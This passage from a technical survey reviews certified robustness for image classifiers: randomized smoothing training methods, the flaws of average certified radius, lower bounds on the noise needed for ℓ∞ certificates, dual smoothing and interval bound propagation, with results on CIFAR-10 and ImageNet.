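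A class confined to a ball is a poor model of how a network trained with noise labels images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so all possible images fit inside a ball of radius √d/2. Mohapatra and colleagues concluded that a class confined to this ball has no certifiable region once σ reaches about 0.71. Their own noise-trained networks still label between 21% and 73% of each class correctly at σ = 1.00, so these networks must assign classes to points far outside the range of valid images, where the noisy copies fall. The theorem correctly describes how a classifier fails when it has not learned to do this.

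The shrinking theorems explain why some classes lose more accuracy than others. Accuracy on cats, the worst class at both noise levels, fell from about 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.00, while the best class fell only from 93% to 73%. The drop in clean accuracy from 83% to 47% that Cohen and colleagues reported was therefore probably much larger for some classes. Neither paper measured how much of the loss came from each of shrunken regions, lost information and the network's difficulty in learning from noisy images.

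### Training on noisy copies

The standard remedy is noise augmentation, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to every training image, usually at the σ used later for voting. This extends each class's region out to the distances where noisy copies lie. Without it, accuracy collapses at a much lower noise level, as Gao and colleagues also observed. Noise augmentation has produced the largest gain of any training method for smoothing, and the 2019 results in the previous section's tables all include it.

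Training on several noisy copies of each image at every step raises accuracy a little more. In one experiment with four copies, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.3% at σ = 0.25, 68.7% at 0.50 and 51.5% at 1.00, compared with 77%, 66% and 47% in 2019. Mohapatra and colleagues found that ten copies raised the accuracy of the worst class at σ = 1.00 from 22% to 28%, but 50 copies lowered it to 3%. They attributed the remaining imbalance between classes to noise training itself, which enlarges compact classes more than spread-out ones and does not exactly cancel the shrinking caused by smoothing.

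### Methods that give up clean accuracy for radius

Three later methods train the base classifier to agree with itself under noise, which raises p_A and so the certified radius.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduced adversarial training of the smoothed classifier. At each step, the algorithm searches within a chosen ℓ2 distance of the training image for the change that most reduces the smoothed classifier's probability of the correct class. It estimates that probability by averaging the network's outputs over a few noisy copies. It then adds noise to the altered image and trains the network on the result. The algorithm attacks the average because an attack on the base classifier alone finds images that fool that classifier under noise but may not change the smoothed classifier's vote.

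MACER, from Zhai and colleagues, directly maximizes an estimate of the certified radius, without using adversarial attacks during training. Consistency regularization, which Jeong and Shin proposed in 2020, penalizes the network when its predictions differ across noisy copies of the same image.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with noise augmentation that uses four copies per image. At σ = 0.50 their results, in per cent, were:

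| Training method | Clean | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| Adversarial training | 65.3 | 57.8 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 |
| MACER | 64.7 | 57.4 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 19.2 |
| Consistency | 64.1 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 22.6 |

All three lose three to five points of clean accuracy, neither gain nor lose at radius 0.25, and gain 10 to 12 points at radius 1. This is a far better trade-off than adding noise. Doubling σ to 1.00 with plain noise augmentation lowers clean accuracy by 17 points, leaves certified accuracy at radius 1 at 23.8%, and raises it at radius 1.5 only to 13.1%. The consistency model at σ = 0.50 has higher certified accuracy than that model at every radius up to 1.75.

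The loss of clean accuracy varies with the noise level. At σ = 0.25, adversarial training lost 8 points of clean accuracy and gained 15 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.75, while MACER lost under 3 and gained 8. At σ = 1.00, MACER's clean accuracy fell 12 points, from 51.5% to 39.5%, and its certified accuracy at radius 1.5 rose 11 points. At the same noise level and radius, consistency regularization lost 6 points and gained 10.

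In adversarial training, the size of the attack controls the tradeoff between clean and certified accuracy. In one set of CIFAR-10 runs at σ = 0.50, Salman and colleagues obtained 64% clean accuracy and 30% certified accuracy at radius 1 when the attack could move images by up to 0.25. When it could move them by up to 2, clean accuracy was 47% and certified accuracy was 35%. Small attacks sometimes do not lower clean accuracy. At σ = 0.12 with an attack size of 0.25, one model had 84% clean accuracy, compared with 81% for the noise-trained baseline. On ImageNet, their best model at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 had 54.6% clean accuracy and 38.2% certified accuracy, compared with 57.2% and 28.6% for the corresponding 2019 model.

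Extra training data mostly helps at small radii. When Salman and colleagues pretrained their CIFAR-10 networks on ImageNet, the best certified accuracy at radius 0.25 rose from 73% to 80%, but at radius 1 it stayed at 38%.

### Ensembles

An ensemble can raise clean accuracy and certified radius together. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) trained several networks that differed only in their random seed and used the average of their class scores as the base classifier. The margin between the correct class and a rival varies from one noisy copy of the input to the next, and averaging reduces the part of this variation that the networks do not share. If ζ is the correlation between the networks, averaging k of them multiplies the margin's variance by (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k, which approaches ζ as k grows. When the margin averaged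 over the noise favours the correct class, a smaller variance means that the correct class beats the rival on more noisy copies.

They tested this with ten networks on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Training method | Networks | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 1 | 65.8 | 42.2 | 22.0 | 10.8 |
| Noise augmentation | 10 | 69.0 | 49.8 | 29.8 | 15.0 |
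| Consistency | 1 | 63.2 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 22.4 |
| Consistency | 10 | 65.0 | 49.4 | 38.6 | 26.2 |
| Adversarial training | 1 | 52.6 | 46.0 | 37.2 | 28.0 |
| Adversarial training | 10 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 38.8 | 30.4 |

Noise-trained networks gained the most, 3 points of clean accuracy and 8 points of certified accuracy at radius 1. The adversarially trained networks gained no clean accuracy, perhaps because their training had already made their predictions stable under noise. These figures come from 500 test images, so differences of one or two points mean little. On ImageNet at σ = 1.00, using three noise-trained networks instead of one left clean accuracy at about 44% and raised certified accuracy at radius 2 from 19.4% to 23.2%.

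An ensemble receives the same noisy copies as a single network and cannot restore information that the noise removed, so its three-point gain in clean accuracy must come from reducing the loss caused by imperfect learning. Neither the strip nor the ten-image example includes that part of the loss.

Ten networks take ten times as much computation per noisy copy as one, but using the same computation on more copies helps less. For one example image, 50 networks raised the expected certified radius by 191%, while 50 times as many copies for a single network raised it by 28%. Horváth and colleagues also reduced the computation by stopping early when a few copies were enough to decide whether the image could be certified at a chosen radius, or when the first few networks agreed. For ten networks at a radius of 0.25, this made certification 67 times faster.

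### Why average certified radius misleads

Many papers on training methods summarize a model by its average certified radius, the mean radius over all test images, counting images it gets wrong as zero. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on general smoothing methods published at major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customized the model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on this average alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

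The average certified radius gives more weight to improvements on images that are already easy. Because the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), raising one image's p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much as raising another's from 0 to about 0.78. Near the highest p_A that 100,000 samples can establish, a small increase adds more than 1,000 times as much as the same increase just above one half. An image whose p_A is below one half adds nothing.

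A classifier that ignores its input can have a higher average certified radius than one with perfect clean accuracy. Sun and colleagues compared two such classifiers on a problem with two equally common classes and σ = 1. The first always returns the same class, so it is right on half the images. The second labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly, which is enough for perfect clean accuracy. The constant classifier has the higher average radius with 50 samples (0.565 to 0.544), is slightly behind with 100 (0.750 to 0.756), and leads again with 200 (0.913 to 0.909). Its lead keeps growing with more samples, and its average radius has no upper limit.

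The bias also shows up in trained models. On CIFAR-10, every method that Sun and colleagues compared with noise augmentation gave more images a p_A near 1 and more images a p_A near 0. At σ = 0.50, noise augmentation had an average radius of 0.562. MACER raised it to 0.680 and lowered clean accuracy by 4.0 points, while consistency regularization raised it to 0.716 and lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points.

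Sun and colleagues deliberately favoured easy images in training to test whether this was enough to explain the reported progress. Partway through training, they discarded images with a low p_A, then drew the remaining ones more often the larger their certified radius. They also replaced random noise with noise of the same length chosen to make the network fail. The method gave the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels, including 0.760 at σ = 0.50, where clean accuracy was only 59.3%. On ImageNet it reproduced 85% to 97% of the best gain in average radius over noise augmentation.

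In their breakdown by step, discarding and redrawing images without the adversarial noise gave 68.5% clean accuracy at σ = 0.50, against 68.7% for noise augmentation, and raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 23.7% to 32.4%. At σ = 0.25, it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 by 6 points. At these noise levels, the network would probably have got most of the discarded images wrong anyway. The adversarial noise caused most of the loss of clean accuracy, lowering it to 63.4% when used alone.

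The claimed gains are therefore real at large radii, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, but a higher average radius does not show that a method has reduced the accuracy cost of smoothing. They recommend reporting the best-σ curve and publishing the distribution of p_A over the test images for each model. The best-σ curve is a poor guide to accuracy cost because, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) points out, no single σ does well at both small and large radii. The distribution of p_A is more useful for this purpose because a reader can use it to work out both the clean accuracy and the certified accuracy at every radius for the same σ.

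## Proofs from 2020 that smoothing cannot certify large ℓ∞ radii in high dimension

The 2019 theorem pairs Gaussian noise with the ℓ2 norm. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would suit other norms equally well. Researchers soon found that Laplace noise gives ℓ1 certificates and that a discrete distribution gives certificates against attacks that change a limited number of pixels. For ℓ∞, the norm that most work on attacks uses, several papers from 2020 proved that the size of the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of pixel values whatever its distribution, as it does for Gaussian noise.

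### Noise cancels across pixels and an attack adds up

A base classifier could label CIFAR-10 images by their average brightness, the mean of all d = 3,072 pixel values. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 raises some values and lowers others, so most of it cancels and the mean typically moves by only 0.0045. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255 can raise every value, and therefore the mean, by 0.031, about seven times as much. Noise can mask this attack only if σ is comparable to ε√d, which is 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet.

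A better distribution could hide this attack by adding one random amount to all pixel values, and an amount of about 0.05 would barely harm the image. But the attacker could then brighten the left half and darken the right half, or brighten and darken alternate rows, which leaves the mean unchanged. Every such pattern of raised and lowered values has an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. The noise has to hide all of them, and there are too many for any distribution to do so with little harm to the image.

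### A lower bound for every noise distribution

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved this for every noise distribution, including those with correlated pixels. For a threshold δ between 0 and 1, a smoothed classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if every input with a score gap p_A − p_B above δ keeps its label under all perturbations v of norm up to ε. (Earlier sections used δ for the perturbation.) With a small δ, even images with a narrow majority get the guarantee, which requires more noise.

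Suppose that a noise distribution makes the smoothed classifier (ε, δ)-robust in the ℓp norm for every possible base classifier, and that p is above 2. Then for at least 99% of the pixel values, the noise η satisfies

E[η_i²] = Ω(ε² d^(1−2/p) (1−δ)/δ²).

The symbol Ω means "at least a fixed constant times". For ℓ∞ the exponent 1 − 2/p is 1, so the variance grows in proportion to d and the standard deviation in proportion to √d. For p = 2 the exponent is 0, so the same amount of noise per pixel suffices in any dimension. Blum and colleagues call this a phase transition at p = 2.

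The proof first turns the guarantee into a condition on the noise alone. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of points. Suppose that, for some permitted v, the distance between the noise distributions around an image x and around x + v were more than δ. Some set S would then lose more than δ of the noise when the image moves by v. Blum and colleagues construct a two-class base classifier that returns class 1 more often inside S than outside it, with probabilities chosen so that class 1 gets exactly half of the votes at x + v and more than ½ + δ/2 at x. The gap between the two classes' vote shares at x is above δ, yet the label changes if ties go to the other class, so the guarantee fails. Any noise that works for all base classifiers must therefore keep the total variation distance at or below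 δ for every permitted v.

Next, suppose that shifting noise on a line by ε changes no probability by more than δ. If the line is divided into intervals of width ε, the proof shows that the shares of noise in any two of them differ by at most δ. Intervals far enough away hold arbitrarily little noise, so no interval can hold more than δ of it. The noise must then spread over a length of at least about ε/δ, and its mean square is at least ε²(1−δ)/(200δ²).

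In d dimensions, the noise must spread this much along the direction of every permitted perturbation, in proportion to the perturbation's ℓ2 length. The longest perturbations in the ℓ∞ ball raise or lower every value by ε and have length ε√d. When d is a power of two, d of these can be chosen to be mutually perpendicular, and for any other d a similar construction on a subset of the pixels gives more than d/2. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared lengths of the noise's components along perpendicular directions add up, so the expected squared length of the noise is at least ε²d²(1−δ)/(800δ²). Dividing by d gives an average variance per pixel value of at least ε²d(1−δ)/(800δ²).

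Blum and colleagues show that a distribution cannot meet this average by putting enormous noise on a few pixel values and little on the rest. They remove the value with the largest variance and repeat the argument in d − 1 dimensions, then in d − 2, and so on. After they remove 99% of the values, the bound for the remaining d/100 is 100 times smaller but still proportional to d.

Gaussian noise is close to the best possible by this measure. With σ = 4.5ε√d/δ it always meets the total variation condition for ℓ∞, so its σ grows at the same rate as the lower bound. Noise drawn uniformly from an interval in each coordinate does far worse, even though it fills a cube, the same shape as an ℓ∞ ball. Its variance grows as d² instead of d. For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.99, covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 takes a standard deviation of about 41 with uniform noise and 0.75 with Gaussian noise.

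### The Gaussian case at 8/255

An ℓ2 radius has to be √d times as large as the ℓ∞ radius it covers, so the σ that Gaussian smoothing needs follows from the 2019 formula:

σ = ε√d / Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33, so σ is 1.74/2.33 = 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 12.17/2.33 = 5.2 on ImageNet. The table lists σ for other values of p_A, and the least noise that Blum and colleagues' bound allows for any distribution at the same score gap.

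| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian σ needed, p_A = 0.75 | 2.6 | 18.0 |
| Gaussian σ needed, p_A = 0.99 | 0.75 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian σ needed, all 100,000 copies agree | 0.46 | 3.2 |
| Lower bound for any noise, p_A = 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Lower bound for any noise, p_A = 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.06 |

The lower bound on the noise is 30 to 80 times smaller than the amount Gaussian smoothing requires. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimize their constants, so the true minimum is probably much closer to the Gaussian figures. The theorem as proved shows how fast the noise must grow with d, but it does not rule out that some unknown distribution could certify a radius of 8/255 on ImageNet with tolerable noise.

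The paper's description of the required noise as heavy-tailed also needs a qualification, because the noise needs a heavy tail only if its scale stays fixed as the dimension grows without limit. If each pixel value gets independent noise from the same distribution, the theorem gives a lower bound on the chance of a very large value, but the bound has to hold at only one distance. Gaussian noise with a large enough σ meets it in any given dimension.

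### What the other proofs add

Four other papers proved similar limits with different methods. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) describes geometrically which noise distributions are best for a given norm and uses them to improve certified accuracy for ℓ1. It also proves that, for p above 2, certificates based on class frequencies under noise cannot be useful at ℓp radii beyond the order of d^(1/p − 1/2). For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d, the same rate Blum and colleagues found.

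In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) bounded the certified radius directly instead of the noise. They proved that if the noise on each pixel value is independent and identically distributed, the largest certifiable ℓp radius falls in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). This result is easier to compare with measured radii than the theorem of Blum and colleagues, but it covers fewer distributions because it excludes correlated noise. Kumar and colleagues also analyzed the generalized Gaussian and uniform noise families.

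In *Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees*, Hayes (2020) studied certificates based on divergences, as Li, Wang and colleagues had in 2018. He derived certificates for general ℓp norms and found that the certifiable radius vanishes as p increases.

None of these results covers the ℓ2 norm. In *Completing the Picture*, Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021) extended them to ℓ2 for a much larger family of distributions, those symmetric about the origin. They concluded that the certified ℓ2 radius also falls as d grows, in proportion to 1/√d. This appears to contradict the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, whose radii were no smaller than those on CIFAR-10. The conclusion depends on what is held fixed as d grows.

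### From required noise to lost accuracy

None of these theorems is about accuracy. Blum and colleagues inferred that accuracy must fall because pixel values are bounded but the required noise grows without limit as images get larger, so it must eventually hide the useful information. Kumar and colleagues said only that noise this large may lower accuracy. Blum and colleagues' inference assumes that large images are no easier to recognize under noise than small ones, which is usually false.

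Averaging a block of k × k pixels divides the standard deviation of independent noise by k. At σ = 5.2 on ImageNet, the noise on each pixel value is about five times the range from black to white. Averaging over blocks of 16 × 16 pixels reduces it to 0.33 and leaves a thumbnail of 14 × 14 pixels. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.75, averaging over blocks of 2 × 2 leaves a thumbnail of 16 × 16 with noise of 0.37. Certifying a radius of 8/255 therefore leaves a classifier with about the same picture on both datasets, even though ImageNet images have 49 times as many pixel values. A noisy thumbnail may be enough to distinguish CIFAR-10 classes such as ships and horses, but it is less likely to be enough for ImageNet's thousand classes, which include many breeds of dog.

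Blum and colleagues tested the theorem's scaling by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels and raising σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The three curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius were similar, and they took this as support for the claim that the certified radius is proportional to σ/√d. In this experiment, four times as many dimensions and twice the noise also did little harm to accuracy. However, enlarged images contain no new detail, so the experiment does not represent larger photographs used for their detail.

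The accuracy loss at 8/255 is still severe on both datasets, for different reasons. On CIFAR-10, a σ of 0.75 lies between two noise levels that Cohen and colleagues tested, which gave clean accuracies of 66% and 47%. The smoothed classifier still labels many images correctly, but few images reach a p_A of 0.99. The 2019 models certified at most 14% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, and 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74.

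On ImageNet, even clean accuracy would probably fall sharply. The 2019 tables stop at σ = 1.00, where it was 44%, 13 points lower than at σ = 0.50. If each further doubling of σ lowered it by another 13 points, it would be about 13% at σ = 5.2. This is a crude extrapolation from old results. Better base classifiers would be more accurate at every noise level, but they would have to handle a σ more than five times the largest in those tables.

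### What the theorems assume

The proofs apply to certificates that use only the class probabilities at a single point and must hold for every base classifier with those probabilities. The certified radius can be much smaller than the robust radius, especially in ℓ∞.

Suppose a base classifier looks at only one pixel value, and that value is 0.6 from the threshold where the label changes. Smoothing leaves this classifier unchanged because it is linear. No ℓ∞ perturbation below 0.6 can change its label, but the certificate gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.6 and hence an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.011 on CIFAR-10. The classifier that measures average brightness has the same class probabilities at the same ℓ2 distance from its threshold, and its exact ℓ∞ radius is 0.011. A certificate computed from the probabilities alone must therefore give both classifiers the same radius.

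The theorems do not cover Lipschitz networks or bound propagation, because those methods use the network's weights to certify robustness. The theorems therefore do not imply that ℓ∞ robustness is impossible in high dimension, or that a smoothed classifier lacks it.

The theorems also assume that the user wants a guarantee over the whole ℓ∞ ball. Blum and colleagues suggested first reducing the dimension of the images, for example with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which images vary most. This can help against some attacks, because it removes any perturbation in a discarded direction. But photographs vary a lot in overall brightness, so the reduction would keep a uniform brightening by ε, which would still have an ℓ2 length of ε√d. Reducing the dimension enlarges the certified region without necessarily enlarging the largest ℓ∞ ball inside it.

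### Certificates that use more information

Another response is to keep the same smoothed classifier but measure more about the base classifier than its class frequencies under one noise distribution. This increases the certified radius without changing clean accuracy.

The potential gain is large. Suppose that f returns class A inside a ball around the image that contains 99% of the noisy copies, and class B outside it. From p_A = 0.99 alone, the 2019 theorem certifies 2.33σ. But when the attacker moves the image, the noisy copies move mostly sideways relative to the ball, because in high dimension almost all noise is nearly perpendicular to the attack. Class A keeps its majority until the attack reaches about 13.6σ on CIFAR-10 and 35.8σ on ImageNet. For such a classifier, σ = 0.34 would be enough to withstand an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on ImageNet, whereas a certificate based on the class probabilities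 alone would need σ = 5.2.

A certificate could use this if it had evidence that f almost never errs inside the ball. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) obtains this evidence by sampling from a second noise distribution. According to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023), the first distribution is a generalized Gaussian and the second is a truncated version of it that produces only points near the image. The 2022 paper proves that the method can certify an ℓ2 radius that grows as √d. Converting this to ℓ∞ would give a radius that does not shrink with dimension.

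Finite sampling removes most of this gain. Even if 100,000 copies drawn from inside the ball all return A, up to 0.007% of the points there could belong to another class. Those points could form a slab at the edge of the ball, more than 3.8σ from the image in one direction. An attack of 3.8σ in that direction would move half of the noisy copies into the slab. With Gaussian noise and 100,000 samples, the second distribution can therefore raise the radius in the example from 2.33σ to at most about 3.8σ, whatever the dimension. Other symmetric noise has a similar limit at a different multiple of σ. The radius appears to grow with √d only when f is known with near-certainty, which no practical number of samples can provide.

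*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing: A Theoretical Analysis*, also from 2022, makes a more general case for this approach. It attributes the limits to certificates that ignore the curvature of the decision boundary, and proposes probing the boundary with several noise distributions. Other researchers have used the gradient of the smoothed classifier as extra information. Kumari and colleagues judge that these methods add computation to a procedure that already needs a lot of it, and that the gains from gradients are bounded.

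### Whether the ℓ2 radius falls with resolution

Cohen and colleagues argued that smoothing can certify a larger radius at higher resolution because it can use a larger σ. Their example compares a photograph at 56 × 56 pixels with the same photograph at 224 × 224, both with noise of σ = 0.5. The content of the larger image remains much easier to make out.

Average pooling, which replaces each 2 × 2 block of pixels with its mean, makes the argument exact. A base classifier for small images that has a certain p_A at noise level σ can also classify images with twice the height and width if they are pooled first. Pooling reduces noise of 2σ on the large image to σ, so p_A and clean accuracy are unchanged, and the certified radius doubles to 2σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

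The doubled radius gives no more protection against the same visible change, because a perturbation that is constant over each block has twice the ℓ2 length on the large image as on the small one. Cohen and colleagues made this point when they called a fixed ℓ2 radius less impressive at high resolution. In ℓ∞ the gain disappears, because the ℓ2 radius is divided by √d, which also doubles.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, start from the opposite premise, that the ℓ2 radius falls as 1/√d. They rely on the bound of Wu and colleagues, under which the radius is less than 5/√d times the radius of a ball around the image that contains about a fraction p_A of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is nearly σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel. At p_A = 0.999, the bound is 5.2σ on CIFAR-10 and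 5.0σ on ImageNet, while the 2019 theorem of Cohen and colleagues certifies 3.09σ on both. Xia and colleagues' plot shows a decline because they set σ = 1/√d. On ImageNet this would be 0.0026, about a hundredth of the smallest σ Cohen and colleagues used.

The disagreement is about which quantities are held fixed. The table shows the effect of doubling the image's height and width with p_A held fixed.

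| Held fixed | σ | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length of the noise, σ√d | halves | halves | falls to a quarter |
| Noise per pixel value, σ | same | same | halves |
| Noise after pooling, σ/√d | doubles | doubles | same |

The 1/√d decline applies to the first row, and the resolution argument applies to the last. There is no reason to choose the first row, since a large image does not need less noise per pixel than a small one. But p_A stays the same in the last row only if the classifier does not need finer detail than the small image contains.

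Measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet falls between the second and third rows. ImageNet images have seven times the height and width of CIFAR-10 images, so by the pooling argument they would tolerate seven times as much noise. The next table compares how much clean accuracy the 2019 models lose relative to the same undefended networks as before.

| CIFAR-10 σ | Loss (points) | ImageNet σ | Loss (points) |
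|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 12.5 | 0.25 | 10.5 |
| 0.25 | 18.5 | 0.50 | 20.5 |
| 0.50 | 29.5 | 1.00 | 33.5 |

For a similar loss in accuracy, ImageNet tolerates about twice as much noise as CIFAR-10. Its ℓ2 radius at a given p_A is therefore about twice as large, but its ℓ∞ radius is about 3.5 times smaller. This suggests that higher resolution somewhat reduces the accuracy lost to ℓ2 certification and considerably increases the accuracy lost to ℓ∞ certification, although the two tasks differ in more than resolution, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

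### Smoothing two halves of an image

Xia and colleagues address this problem with Dual Randomized Smoothing, which smooths two smaller images instead of one large one. They divide the image into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. One sub-image takes the two pixels on one diagonal of each block and the other takes the remaining two, so each has half the pixels and most of the visible content. Two networks classify noisy copies of the two sub-images, and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the largest sum of the two probabilities. Sun, Mao and Vechev's 2025 method has the same name but is different.

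An attacker now has to divide the perturbation between the sub-images. If the correct class has probabilities p_l and p_r on them, the ℓ2 lengths of the two parts must add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) + Φ⁻¹(p_r)) to change the label. The cheapest way to reach a given sum is to split it equally, which gives the whole perturbation a length of the sum divided by √2. The certified radius is therefore

R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p_l) + Φ⁻¹(p_r)).

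When both probabilities are p, this radius is √2 σΦ⁻¹(p), or 1.41 times the ordinary radius. At σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, it is 0.82 instead of 0.58. A user who does not want a larger radius can instead lower σ by the same factor, from 0.25 to 0.18, to gain accuracy.

Xia and colleagues present the method as slowing the decline with dimension to a rate of 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the sizes of the sub-images. With two equal halves, this expression is 2.83/√d, which falls at the same rate as 1/√d. The method increases the radius by a factor of √2 at every resolution but does not change how the required ℓ∞ noise grows.

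The gain in clean accuracy is still substantial. The table compares the two methods at noise levels that give nearly the same radius for the same probabilities, with accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset and training | Ordinary, σ = 0.25 | Two halves, σ = 0.18 | Ordinary, σ = 0.50 | Two halves, σ = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise augmentation | 76.2 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 75.5 | 77.8 | 64.3 | 64.8 |
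| ImageNet, noise augmentation | 67.0 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 61.6 |
| ImageNet, consistency | 64.8 | 69.2 | 56.0 | 59.2 |

With noise augmentation and the better noise level at each radius, certified accuracy also rose from 42.4% to 50.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 48.4% to 52.0% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figures are less certain because they come from 500 test images, compared with 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

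At the same σ, the method raises the limit on the certified radius, but its effect on accuracy is mixed. With two halves at σ = 0.50 and noise augmentation, it reached 54.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet and certified 21.0% of images at radius 2. The 2019 classifier needed σ = 1.00 to certify 19% at that radius, and its clean accuracy was 44%. With consistency training, however, using the method at the original noise levels lowered ImageNet certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 54.0% to 44.6%.

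If all four pixels in each block have the same true value, an ideal classifier would have the same certified radius with either method. Ordinary smoothing at noise √2σ lets it average four pixels, and each sub-image at noise σ lets it average two, so the noise falls to 0.71σ in both cases. The improvement must therefore come from what real networks learn from noisy images, or from using two networks instead of one. Xia and colleagues found a smaller further gain from using an ensemble of two models. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.18, the ensemble raised clean accuracy from 83.4% to 84.7% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.2% to 54.6%.

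## Bound-propagation training since 2018 and the ℓ∞ comparison with smoothing

The 2020 proofs do not apply to bound propagation, which loses accuracy for a different reason. Its bounds for an ordinary network are far too wide to certify anything, so the network must be trained to have narrow bounds, and this restricts what it can learn.

### Interval bound propagation on two neurons

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest version, replaces each number the network computes with an interval that must contain it. An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs plus a constant. If each input x_i lies within r_i of a centre c_i, then Σw_i x_i + b lies within Σ|w_i|r_i of Σw_i c_i + b. The width depends on the absolute values of the weights, so every nonzero weight widens the interval. A ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, and IBP applies it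 to both ends of the interval.

An example network has two inputs, both equal to 0.5, and an attacker can change each by up to ε = 0.1. Its two hidden neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The margin of the correct class over its rival is m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.65.

| Quantity | Value at the image | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
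| x₁ + x₂ | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| h₁ | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| m | 0.35 | −0.05 to 0.55 | 0.15 to 0.55 |

The true margin is always positive, so no attack within the limit succeeds, but IBP cannot certify the image because its interval includes negative values. The lower end of the interval combines h₁ = 0.8, which requires both inputs to be 0.4, with h₂ = 0.2, which requires x₁ to be 0.6. No single image meets both conditions. For any ε, IBP's lower bound is 0.35 − 4ε and the true minimum is 0.35 − 2ε. IBP therefore certifies a radius of 0.0875, half the true radius of 0.175.

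This error compounds with depth. If a layer replaces the pair (a, b) with ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2), two such layers in a row return the original pair, but IBP widens the intervals by a factor of √2 at each layer. After ten layers the network still outputs its input, but the IBP intervals are 32 times too wide. The ReLUs between the layers have no effect if added constants keep every value positive. Mao and colleagues report that IBP's error grows exponentially with depth, and the standard architecture in this field has only seven layers.

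### How training for narrow intervals removes weights

IBP training computes an interval for every class score. It then trains the network on the worst combination, in which the correct class has the lowest score in its interval and every other class has the highest in its own.

For a linear classifier, the worst-case margin is the margin at the image minus εΣ|w_i|, so training penalizes the size of the weights in proportion to ε. With two equally common classes, a weight on a pixel value raises the average worst-case margin only if the class averages at that pixel differ by more than 2ε, which is 0.016 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and 0.063 at 8/255. The bound is exact for a linear classifier, so this part of the accuracy loss comes from the attacker's real ability to erase small differences between the classes.

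In deeper networks, loose bounds add to the penalty. If training sets the weight on h₂ to zero in the two-neuron network, IBP's lower bound rises from 0.35 − 4ε to 0.35 − 2ε and the certified radius doubles. But if another image, with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, belongs to the rival class, removing h₂ changes its margin from −0.45, which is correct, to +0.35, so the network mislabels it.

Training can also push a neuron's whole input interval below zero. The neuron then outputs exactly zero, which adds no interval width and carries no information. Mao and colleagues measured the share of neurons active on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training kept more neurons active at the larger radius, but none of the certified training methods did.

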